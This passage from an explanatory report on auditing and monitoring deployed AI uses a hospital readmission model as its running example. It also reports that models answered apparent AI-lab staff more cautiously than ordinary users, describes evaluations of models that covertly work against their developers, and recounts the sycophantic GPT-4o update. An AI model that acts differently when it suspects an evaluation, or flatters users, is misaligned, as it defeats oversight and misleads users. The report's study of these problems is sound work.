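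Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. The plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports and act on them. A more truthful audit of the hospital's model would help patients only if somebody had the power to make the hospital respond.

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. A 2024 UK government study, cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists. A British regulator could probably choose among them at random, but many countries have hardly any such firms.

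Backchecks may be easier for AI than for factories. Pollution can change between two visits, but a stored patient record stays the same, so a difference between two teams' results must come from their methods or their judgement. A single hospital can arrange backchecks and a fixed fee without a change in the law. It would need a regulator or an association of hospitals to assign auditors at random and pay them centrally.

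### What each level of access can establish

An independent auditor still needs something to examine. Some findings require only published figures, while others require the model itself or conversations with staff.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as decisions and published figures | Whether public claims agree with each other, and sometimes error rates, if outcomes are public too | Errors that appear in no public record |
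| Query access, meaning the right to send inputs and see the outputs | How an answer changes when one detail of the input changes | How often the system is right about the people it is used on |
| Decision logs with outcomes | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration in real use, by group | Why errors happen, and outcomes that the logs missed |
| Training data | Whether a group is missing, or the label measures the wrong thing | How people use the results |
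| Model internals, such as code and parameters | Which inputs drive a score, and whether the running version is the approved one | Whether the system helps anyone in practice |
| Staff and documents | Who knew of a fault, why someone chose a threshold, whether nurses follow the flags | Whether what people say is true, until the auditor checks it against data |

Public information is sometimes enough to reveal problems in a system. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used published methodology to rebuild a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta, a province of Argentina. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the laboratory found contaminated training data and bias in the database.

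Diakopoulos treats query access as the minimum for auditing a model. Query access allowed Indian researchers to show that commercial face and speech services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks, because they could use test photographs and recordings for which they already knew the right answers. The hospital's auditor could send the model invented patient records to learn how an extra year of age changes the risk score, but could not check whether the score is accurate, because invented patients have no real readmission outcomes to compare it with.

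For predictive systems, the most valuable access is usually to decision logs with outcomes. The hiring study that found adverse impact in particular jobs depended on the vendor's own records of recommendations, because test applications could not have shown which jobs Black applicants had applied for.

Model internals matter more for some questions about language models. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who uses access to a model's parameters to test whether further training would undermine its safeguards. An auditor may also need access from more than one company. Our hospital can show an auditor its discharge letters, but only the provider can show how it built the model that drafts them. The hospital has to ask for this access before it signs the provider's contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

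Query tests can also mislead because a language model may respond differently to an auditor than to an ordinary customer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones did not. An auditor should therefore send tests through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

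Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who receive a million documents can get as little done as those who receive none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. This would be expensive for a hospital, which could reasonably settle for a statistician, a nurse or doctor, and someone who can read the code.

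### A scope of work for the hospital

The hospital's contract with its auditor might read as follows:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the model stay within its approved profile over the past 12 months, overall and for each group? |
| Criteria | The tolerances and floors in the profile; neither side may change them during the audit |
| Version | The auditor checks that the running model matches the profile's checksum, and runs the launch version on this year's patients |
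| Records | The wards' discharge list, all scores and flags, readmissions, phone calls, complaints and changes to the software |
| Fresh sample | 800 patients whom the auditor selects and labels |
| Interviews | The auditor chooses whom to interview, and no manager attends |
| Urgent findings | The auditor tells the board about any apparent breach within one working day |
| Draft report | The hospital has ten working days to point out errors; the auditor decides what to change |
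| Redactions | Patients' identities and security details only; the auditor marks each redaction and states whether it affects a conclusion |
| Publication | On a date in the contract, with a list of everything the auditor requested but did not receive |
| Fee | A fixed sum, whatever the auditor finds |

The fresh sample is the most laborious item and perhaps the most important. Without it, the auditor would be checking the hospital's arithmetic while trusting the hospital's labels. The auditor starts from the wards' discharge list, because a patient whom the model never scored would not appear in the model's own log. From each of groups A and B, the auditor then draws at random 300 patients whom the hospital recorded as staying well and 100 whom it recorded as returning. Two nurses who work for the auditor read each record separately, without seeing whether the model flagged the patient,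 and a doctor settles any disagreement. At ten minutes per record, the nurses need:

800 × 10 × 2 / 60 = 267 hours

Suppose 3,600 of the year's discharged patients belonged to group B. The hospital recorded 360 of them as returning, and the model flagged 288 of these, a sensitivity of 0.80. But among the 300 patients who supposedly stayed well, the auditor finds six who had spent a night on a short-stay ward within 30 days. The profile counts such stays as readmissions, but the hospital's software had left them out. Among all 3,240 of group B's patients recorded as staying well, this suggests:

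3,240 × 6 / 300 = 65 missing cases

The model had flagged only two of the six. If it flagged the same share of all 65, that adds about 22 flagged cases, and the corrected sensitivity is:

(288 + 22) / (360 + 65) = 0.73

This is below the floor, and the hospital could not have discovered it from its own figures. Six cases are too few to be sure, since the true number of missing cases could plausibly be from about 24 to 140. But now that the auditor knows the cause, the hospital can search the short-stay ward's records for all the missing cases. The launch figure may have left out the same patients, so the auditor should correct it too before concluding that the model has become worse.

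The hospital can add a backcheck like those in Gujarat. A nurse from another organisation could reread a random 20% of the sample, or 160 records, in about 27 hours. The auditor should know in advance that some records will be reread, but not which ones.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI companies tried to give outsiders better access by bringing them into their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most powerful AI models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can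 require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier promised that the company would not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements covering four organisations. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

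| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December; no payment from OpenAI |
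| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The argument for having auditors work inside a company is that some risks arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, and that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but a test of the released model cannot show how the company supervised earlier versions.

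This kind of access has already revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report, in which the company was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

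The companies still control much of what the public learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about this. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

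*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the somewhat different limits on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A short delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but delaying a finding that a model treats one group badly mainly leaves customers uninformed for longer.

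OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

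Better access can also weaken independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is a recipe for "cultural capture". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Business ties raise similar doubts. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on training methods, so Apollo's assessors may have to judge methods they helped to test.

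Compared with those in Gujarat, these arrangements leave most of the old incentives in place. The companies choose their assessors and have announced no system of backchecks. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes one incentive to be lenient, but an assessor that wants to be invited back still has a reason to go easy on the company.

The auditor's most useful protection may be the right to describe what was missing. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research can explain the effects of redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. When Anthropic planned changes to a risk report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated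 review, with an appendix on the differences. The hospital's contract borrows both ideas at almost no cost.

The hospital still needs its own audit. The published plans concern alignment and monitoring inside the companies, and even an excellent report on either would not show whether the discharge letters are worse for group B's patients.

### California's rules on who may audit

California is trying to address some of these conflicts by law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that his office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for outside bodies, called "independent verification organizations", to evaluate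 AI, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both mainly govern who does the auditing. An Illinois law from July goes further in one respect by requiring the major developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year.

Companies can reasonably object that a register of auditors comes too early. If nobody has agreed on what a rigorous audit involves, the state may vouch for auditors without knowing whether they can do the work, and clients may trust a registered auditor more than they should. Registration could also add costs that a large consultancy can absorb more easily than a small research group.

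This objection is stronger against technical requirements than against rules on independence. The state can require an auditor to disclose who paid for an audit, or bar it from auditing a system it helped to build, before experts agree on the best test for a language model. Gujarat gives more cause for doubt, because its auditors had certificates that the regulator could withdraw, yet more than a quarter of audits contained a false reading. A register is likely to help only if somebody checks a sample of the registered auditors' work and removes those who fail.

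### Who pays when no law requires an audit

In many countries, the hospital would have little choice of auditor. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audits for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Their count may miss reports that are hard to find, but the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that published audits are rare in these regions.

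They blame money more than a shortage of skill. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, with less than half of one percent for oversight and governance:

4,250,000,000 × 0.005 = about $21 million at most

No major funder of important AI systems in these regions makes an independent evaluation a condition of its support. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to start doing so. They are auditors and would gain from this, but the proposal still has merit because the agency that runs the system would no longer control the auditor's fee if a development bank paid it.

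The one Eticas audit that was published had such a sponsor. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate and that had processed more than 8.6 million visits by 2021. But a bank that has financed a system may not want to read that it failed, so the funder should not be able to block the report either. The parties should agree on publication before the auditor starts, while nobody knows what the report will contain.

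## What to do when performance leaves the approved profile

When a reading falls below a limit, someone has to decide whether to keep using the system for patients while staff look for the cause. At one of Rao and colleagues' workshops, a participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. An escalation path is such a plan, and it sets out in advance who decides what and by when.

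### Four levels of response

The hospital's path for its readmission model has four levels:

| | 1. Confirm | 2. Investigate, with added human checks | 3. Restrict use or roll back | 4. Suspend or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | A reading below a limit, a control chart alarm or a cluster of complaints | The reading is correct, or the complaints are | A formal test shows a breach of the floor, or level 2 runs out of time | The model does worse than nurses would without it, or causes serious harm, and no restriction would protect patients |
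| Who decides | The analyst on duty | The medical director, who chairs the fairness review | The medical director | The head of patient safety, who reports to the board |
| Deadline | Two working days | Checks start within two working days; findings within 30 days | One working day | The same day |
| People to inform | The model's owner | The review group and the nurses who make the calls | Also every ward, the board and any supplier | Also affected patients, and regulators where the law requires it |
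| Exit condition | The reading was wrong, and the analyst records why | Staff have fixed the cause, and the next reading is within the limits | A corrected version passes its tests in every group | A new approval, or permanent withdrawal |

A case can start at any level. For example, if an update gave every patient a risk of zero, the problem would be clear without two days of confirmation. Level 2 has a 30-day limit because people can easily avoid a decision by investigating indefinitely. The law sets separate deadlines for reporting some failures to regulators.

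Notices to staff should describe the problem in numbers of patients, which a ward manager can act on more easily than a change in AUC. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* does this for a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis than it would have in its early years, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

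The path treats a fall from the launch value differently from a proven breach of the floor. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a similar distinction for medical AI that its makers retrain. The software gives each new version one of four decisions, from approval to rejection. In a demonstration on sepsis prediction, one version had a sensitivity of 0.702, which was above the floor of 0.65 but 0.021 below the launch value. The software allowed a drop of only 0.015, so it referred the version to clinicians. If the floor had been its only rule, it would have approved the version.

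The software also raises a separate alarm if the version already in use seems to be failing. If the new version fails too, the hospital may have no safe version to run, which is one reason it needs a fourth level. The sepsis demonstration shows that the rules work as designed, but not that they protect patients, because Afdideh and colleagues engineered most of the failures and chose the limits for illustration. Differences in sensitivity of up to 0.12 between age groups or between the sexes changed none of the decisions. A hospital with such loose limits for groups would have taken no action in the next example.

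### A low reading in group B

Suppose that after several normal quarters, the review finds that the model flagged 468 of 600 returning patients. Its overall sensitivity of 0.78 is within the tolerance of 0.03 and above the floor of 0.75. In group A the model flagged 407 of 510 patients (0.80), but in group B it flagged only 61 of 90 (0.68).

If group B's true sensitivity were still 0.80, the model should have flagged about 72 patients. The difference, in standard deviations, is:

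(61 − 72) / √(90 × 0.80 × 0.20) = −2.90

If performance for group B had not changed, a reading this low would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 quarters (p about 0.002). Allowing for the uncertainty in the launch figure, which came from 180 patients, raises p to about 0.01. Either value is strong evidence that the model has become worse for group B.

The same calculation for the floor gives:

(61 − 67.5) / √(90 × 0.75 × 0.25) = −1.58

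Here p is about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Even so, the model hasn't passed, because the best estimate of group B's sensitivity is 0.68, and most of the plausible range (0.58 to 0.77) is below the floor.

The case therefore belongs at level 2. If the hospital simply waited for the next quarterly review, the model would miss about 11 more of group B's patients than it would have at launch. Withdrawing the model would be worse. Before the hospital had it, nurses chose whom to call and reached 70% of returning patients. If they could still do that in both groups, the options for the next quarter would be:

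| Option | Group A: reached, of 510 | Group B: reached, of 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 407 | 61 | 468 |
| Withdraw it and let nurses choose | 357 | 63 | 420 |
| Keep it and add checks for group B | 407 | 73 | 480 |

Withdrawing the model would help two patients in group B, but 50 in group A would lose their calls. For the added checks, a nurse reads the records of group B's unflagged patients, about 200 a month, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. Around ten of the 200 will return to hospital, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that the nurse identifies four of them. The team can make 800 calls a month and the model's flags use roughly 700, so the nurse can add up to about 100. Staff must log the added calls, because any readmission those calls prevent will make the model look better than it is.

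The review group meets in mid-May, and by the end of the month the hospital will know which of April's patients returned. Most of April's patients went home before the added checks began, and about 30 of those who returned will be from group B. If the model flagged 21 or fewer of these 30, the combined count would be at most 82 of 120, which is significantly below the floor, and the case would move to level 3. If the model's true sensitivity is 0.68, this would happen about two times in three. Testing the same patients twice raises the risk of a false alarm somewhat above 5%, but the hospital can easily reverse a restriction.

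At level 3, a nurse would decide about every patient in group B, using the model's score as one piece of information among others. The medical director could order this without waiting for April's figures if several of the missed patients had come to serious harm. Good figures for April would not close the case, since even 28 flags out of 30 would leave the combined figure at 0.74. But if the analyst found that the count included readmissions to other hospitals, which the profile excludes, correcting it might close the case immediately.

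### Finding the cause

Staff look for a data fault first, because it would distort every later comparison. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists common causes of failure and ways to recognise and repair each one. For example, a routine update to the records software can unintentionally change how it defines a variable, and a more sensitive blood test can change what a detectable result means. For each group, the analyst compares each input's range of values and how often it is missing with the figures from launch.

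Next comes the population. The sepsis model made by Epic Systems, whose tools more than half of US hospitals use, performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The analyst can calculate how much of a fall a new mix of patients would explain. Suppose the readmission model's sensitivity in group B was 0.85 for surgical patients and 0.70 for medical ones, and that two-thirds of the group's returning patients used to be surgical:

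(2/3) × 0.85 + (1/3) × 0.70 = 0.80

If only a third are surgical now:

(1/3) × 0.85 + (2/3) × 0.70 = 0.75

The new mix would explain a fall to 0.75. The further fall to 0.68 would be due to chance or some other cause.

Changes in practice are harder to see in the data. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that predicts sepsis partly from doctors' orders for lactate tests. Doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to associate an order with sepsis. If a new policy makes the test more frequent, an order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis, even though the patients are the same. Doctors and nurses usually know about such changes before an analyst does, so the investigators should ask them what changed and when.

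The last possible cause is a change to the model itself. The analyst compares the model's checksum and threshold with those in the profile at level 1, because this takes minutes, but a full test requires running the launch version on the same 90 patients. If the launch version flags 72 of them and the current version flags 61, an update probably caused the change.

In this case, the ward doctor and the analyst read the records of group B's 29 missed patients. Twelve had their blood tests at an outside clinic that serves many people in group B. The clinic changed its software in January, and its results stopped reaching the hospital. The model replaced each missing result with the median, so very ill patients looked average. The two investigators also check the 61 patients whom the model did flag, because missing results would explain little if they were just as common there. Only four of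 the 61 lacked them. With the results restored, the model flags nine of the twelve:

(61 + 9) / 90 = 0.78

### Choosing a remedy

The hospital can repair the connection to the clinic without changing the model. Other causes need different fixes, and a fix meant for the wrong cause can create a second problem.

A new threshold helps when the model still ranks patients well but the risks it predicts have become too high or too low. The hospital could lower its threshold until specificity fell from 0.70 to the floor of 0.65, which would add 90 false alarms a month and use up nearly all the spare calls. Lowering the threshold only for group B would take fewer calls, but the hospital would then treat patients with the same score differently depending on their group. The review group should take legal advice first.

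Recalibration corrects the risks themselves. A simple version multiplies every patient's odds of readmission by the same number. If the number is 1.25, the patients who now just reach the 10% threshold are those whose old odds were:

(0.10 / 0.90) / 1.25 = 0.089

That corresponds to a risk of 8.2% before recalibration. Recalibrating this way therefore flags the same patients as lowering the threshold to 8.2%, but it also makes the stated risks more accurate. Neither remedy changes how the model ranks patients. If the model has begun to rank group B's sickest patients below healthier ones, the hospital needs better inputs or a retrained model.

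Retraining suits a lasting change in how inputs relate to outcomes, but it can make a model better for some patients and worse for others. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* warns that a model trained on several hospitals' pooled data might overestimate risk in one hospital and underestimate it in another. In the second *AEGIS* demonstration, Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. As the training set grew from 1,350 patients to 2,150, the model's score on the newest scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, while its score on a fixed test set fell from 0.742 to 0.707. The software rejected the later versions because of this fall, which a hospital testing only on recent patients would have missed.

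Rolling back to an earlier version works if an update caused the problem. If the patients changed, the earlier version will have the same problem. Retiring the model is the right choice when no available version does better than the hospital could do without one, or when the hospital no longer makes the decision the model supported.

### Testing a fix in every group

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* recommends checking a changed model against all the measures its makers set earlier, however simple the change seems. Before patients depend on the fixed model, the hospital runs these checks for every group in the profile, because Davis and colleagues found that updates sometimes widened fairness gaps.

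After level 3 or 4, the hospital should also use the reversed floor test, which assumes a breach until the evidence shows otherwise. The past year's discharges include 360 returning patients from group B. To pass, a corrected model must flag at least:

360 × (0.75 + 1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 360)) = 284

A model whose true sensitivity is 0.80 would pass this test about 72% of the time. If it narrowly fails, the hospital can keep the restrictions and wait for more cases. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest running a model silently in a new setting, so that staff can compare its output with events before anyone acts on it. A silent run is also useful after a repair, because staff cannot tell from old records whether the clinic's results now arrive each morning.

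### Sepsis alerts early in the pandemic

Hospitals sometimes have to decide what to do about a model before they can measure its accuracy. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting that they got too many alerts.

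Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 1,363 three weeks after, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

Part of the explanation is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. But this can't explain everything. Even if none of the 3,525 patients who were no longer there would have set off an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only from 9% to:

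953 / 6,634 = 14%

The actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day could have been false or correct warnings about very sick people with COVID-19. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they did not measure the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh is an author of both accounts.

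Stopping the alerts still seems reasonable. Even correct alerts can do harm if nurses have no time to respond, and the usual response assumed a bacterial infection. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. A higher threshold might have preserved the most urgent ones, but nobody yet had the outcome data needed to choose one. The decision was also local. Smaller hospitals in the study did not all see the same change, so a national order to switch off the model could have removed useful alerts from some of them.

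Michigan could act quickly because it had a committee that governed clinical AI and nurses who reported the problem. It would also have seen a warning sign in the number of alerts, which can be counted without labels.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

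By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It was sensible to make the quick, partial fix before the slower, more complete one.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the figures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the flattery, and that users who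 tried the update were more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then tested the update with users and judged it partly by the same kind of approval, so the test could hardly detect a model that pleased people too much.

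Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the version OpenAI rolled back to, from late March, was itself one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also had no measured baseline to return to, because it had no established test for sycophancy. A hospital that rolls back should test the old version against the hospital's current limits, since an earlier approval may have missed the same fault.

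OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### Who can suspend a system

OpenAI's testers could raise doubts about the update, but this did not stop its release. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and how often people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure of success. In October 2025, after OpenAI introduced a safer model, Turley told staff that the model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

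None of this proves bad faith, and OpenAI did withdraw the update within days. But anyone whose success depends on usage has a reason to read doubtful evidence favourably, and when a decision is due the evidence is often doubtful, such as a tester's unease or a p-value of 0.06. The person in charge faces immediate consequences for suspending a system, such as lost income and an awkward admission that the approval was wrong. If the system keeps running, the harm falls on users, who may never learn that it failed them.

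The hospital doesn't sell its model, but the deputy medical director owns it and would find a suspension embarrassing. The profile lets the owner switch the model off alone, and the path lets the head of patient safety do the same. Only the review group can restart it.

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which is meant for smaller companies, has the product owner and the technical lead decide whether to reopen an ethical review, so the company needs no separate oversight body. That may be adequate for routine reviews, but even a small company could give an outside clinician the power to suspend the system.

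A person with no stake in a system's success may also suspend it too readily, since people blame safety officers for harm more often than they thank them for keeping a useful tool running. The hospital therefore requires the board to receive a written comparison of the expected harm with and without the model within five working days of any suspension. The model stays suspended while the board reads the comparison.

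### Helping people already affected

Repairing the connection to the clinic doesn't help patients the model has already missed. The most urgent are those who went home in the past 30 days and whose blood results were missing from the model, because a call may still keep them out of hospital. The analyst reruns the model with the restored results, and a nurse phones everyone it newly flags.

The hospital also contacts the nine readmitted patients whom the model would have flagged without the fault. It tells them what happened, checks their current care and explains how to complain or claim compensation. If calls prevent a quarter of such readmissions, about two of the nine would have stayed at home. Nobody can tell which two, so the hospital treats all nine alike. The search for affected patients has to run from January, when the fault began, until the day of the repair.

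This is possible only if the hospital has stored each patient's inputs, score and model version. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked whether there was some way to backtrack if harm arose, and without these records there may not be.

Redress depends on what the system did. A benefits agency can reopen its decisions and pay what it owes. An employer cannot easily take a job back from the person who got it, but can have someone reassess the rejected applicants and invite the suitable ones to apply for later openings. If a language model left medicines out of discharge letters, the hospital would send corrected letters to patients' family doctors, starting with the most dangerous omissions.

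A chatbot's users are harder to help. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. These cases do not show that the April update caused any particular crisis. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it would have struggled to find the people who most needed a warning. The improvements it announced after the rollback were for future releases.

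### The harm of switching off

The hospital estimates that 48 patients would lose their calls each quarter if it withdrew the model, but that number may be too low. The hospital assumes that nurses can still reach 70% of returning patients on their own judgement, but they may have lost practice while following the model's flags. Finlayson and colleagues describe a mammography system whose users came to rely on it too heavily and became worse at finding disease. Once a year, the hospital can ask nurses to choose whom to call from a sample of past discharges without seeing the flags. This updates the 70% figure and keeps the nurses in practice.

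The alternative to the model can also be biased, as it was in Amsterdam, where the city ended its pilot and returned to caseworkers. A fairness review that examines only the model will miss these biases, so the annual review should also report the nurses' sensitivity for each group.

People can also become attached to a system or build their work around it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work. OpenAI (2026) later set the model's retirement for 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that some users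 loved the model and that it harmed others.

An owner who is replacing a system with a better one can give users a long notice period. If a system is hurting people, the owner should immediately restrict it for those at risk, but can still give everyone else time to switch. The hospital writes its withdrawal notice in advance, with a blank for the date, instructions for choosing patients by hand, and the name of someone the wards can call.

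## What the law requires after release, and New York's record

The hospital set most of the deadlines in its escalation path, but laws can impose others, which vary by country and kind of system. Several of these legal deadlines changed in 2026. Many of these laws require someone to report serious harm, but very few require anyone to keep measuring how a system performs for each group. New York City has required such measurement for hiring software since 2023, and its record shows how the requirement can fail.

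### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, and the AI in many medical devices. The duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delay as 16 months for uses such as hiring and benefits and 12 months for products such as medical devices. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and benefits tools and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

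From then on, a provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written monitoring plan, but the Act does not specify how often. The provider's technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the groups on which it is meant to be used, but the Act's article on monitoring does not mention groups. A provider might therefore measure accuracy for each group before release and only the average afterwards. A regulator could object, since the monitoring has to show that the system still meets the Act's other requirements, but it would be safer for the hospital to require figures for each group in its contract with the provider.

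Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the hospital, because its yearly audit needs all 360 of group B's returning patients and six months of logs would contain only about 180.

A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under EU product law, a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Without that limit, the duty could force the hospital to withdraw a model that still helps more patients than the nurses would without it. The hospital could argue that a model with added checks for group B stays within the limit, and it would need its written comparison of the options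 to support that argument.

A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. If it doesn't, a market surveillance authority can order it to. Providers must also report serious incidents to that authority. The deadline depends on what happened:

- Two days for a widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
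- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

These are the deadlines in the Act as adopted in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the later amendments in the Act's text. Anyone with a report to file should check the current wording there. Reports of injuries from medical devices mostly fall under the EU's separate device rules, which have similar deadlines.

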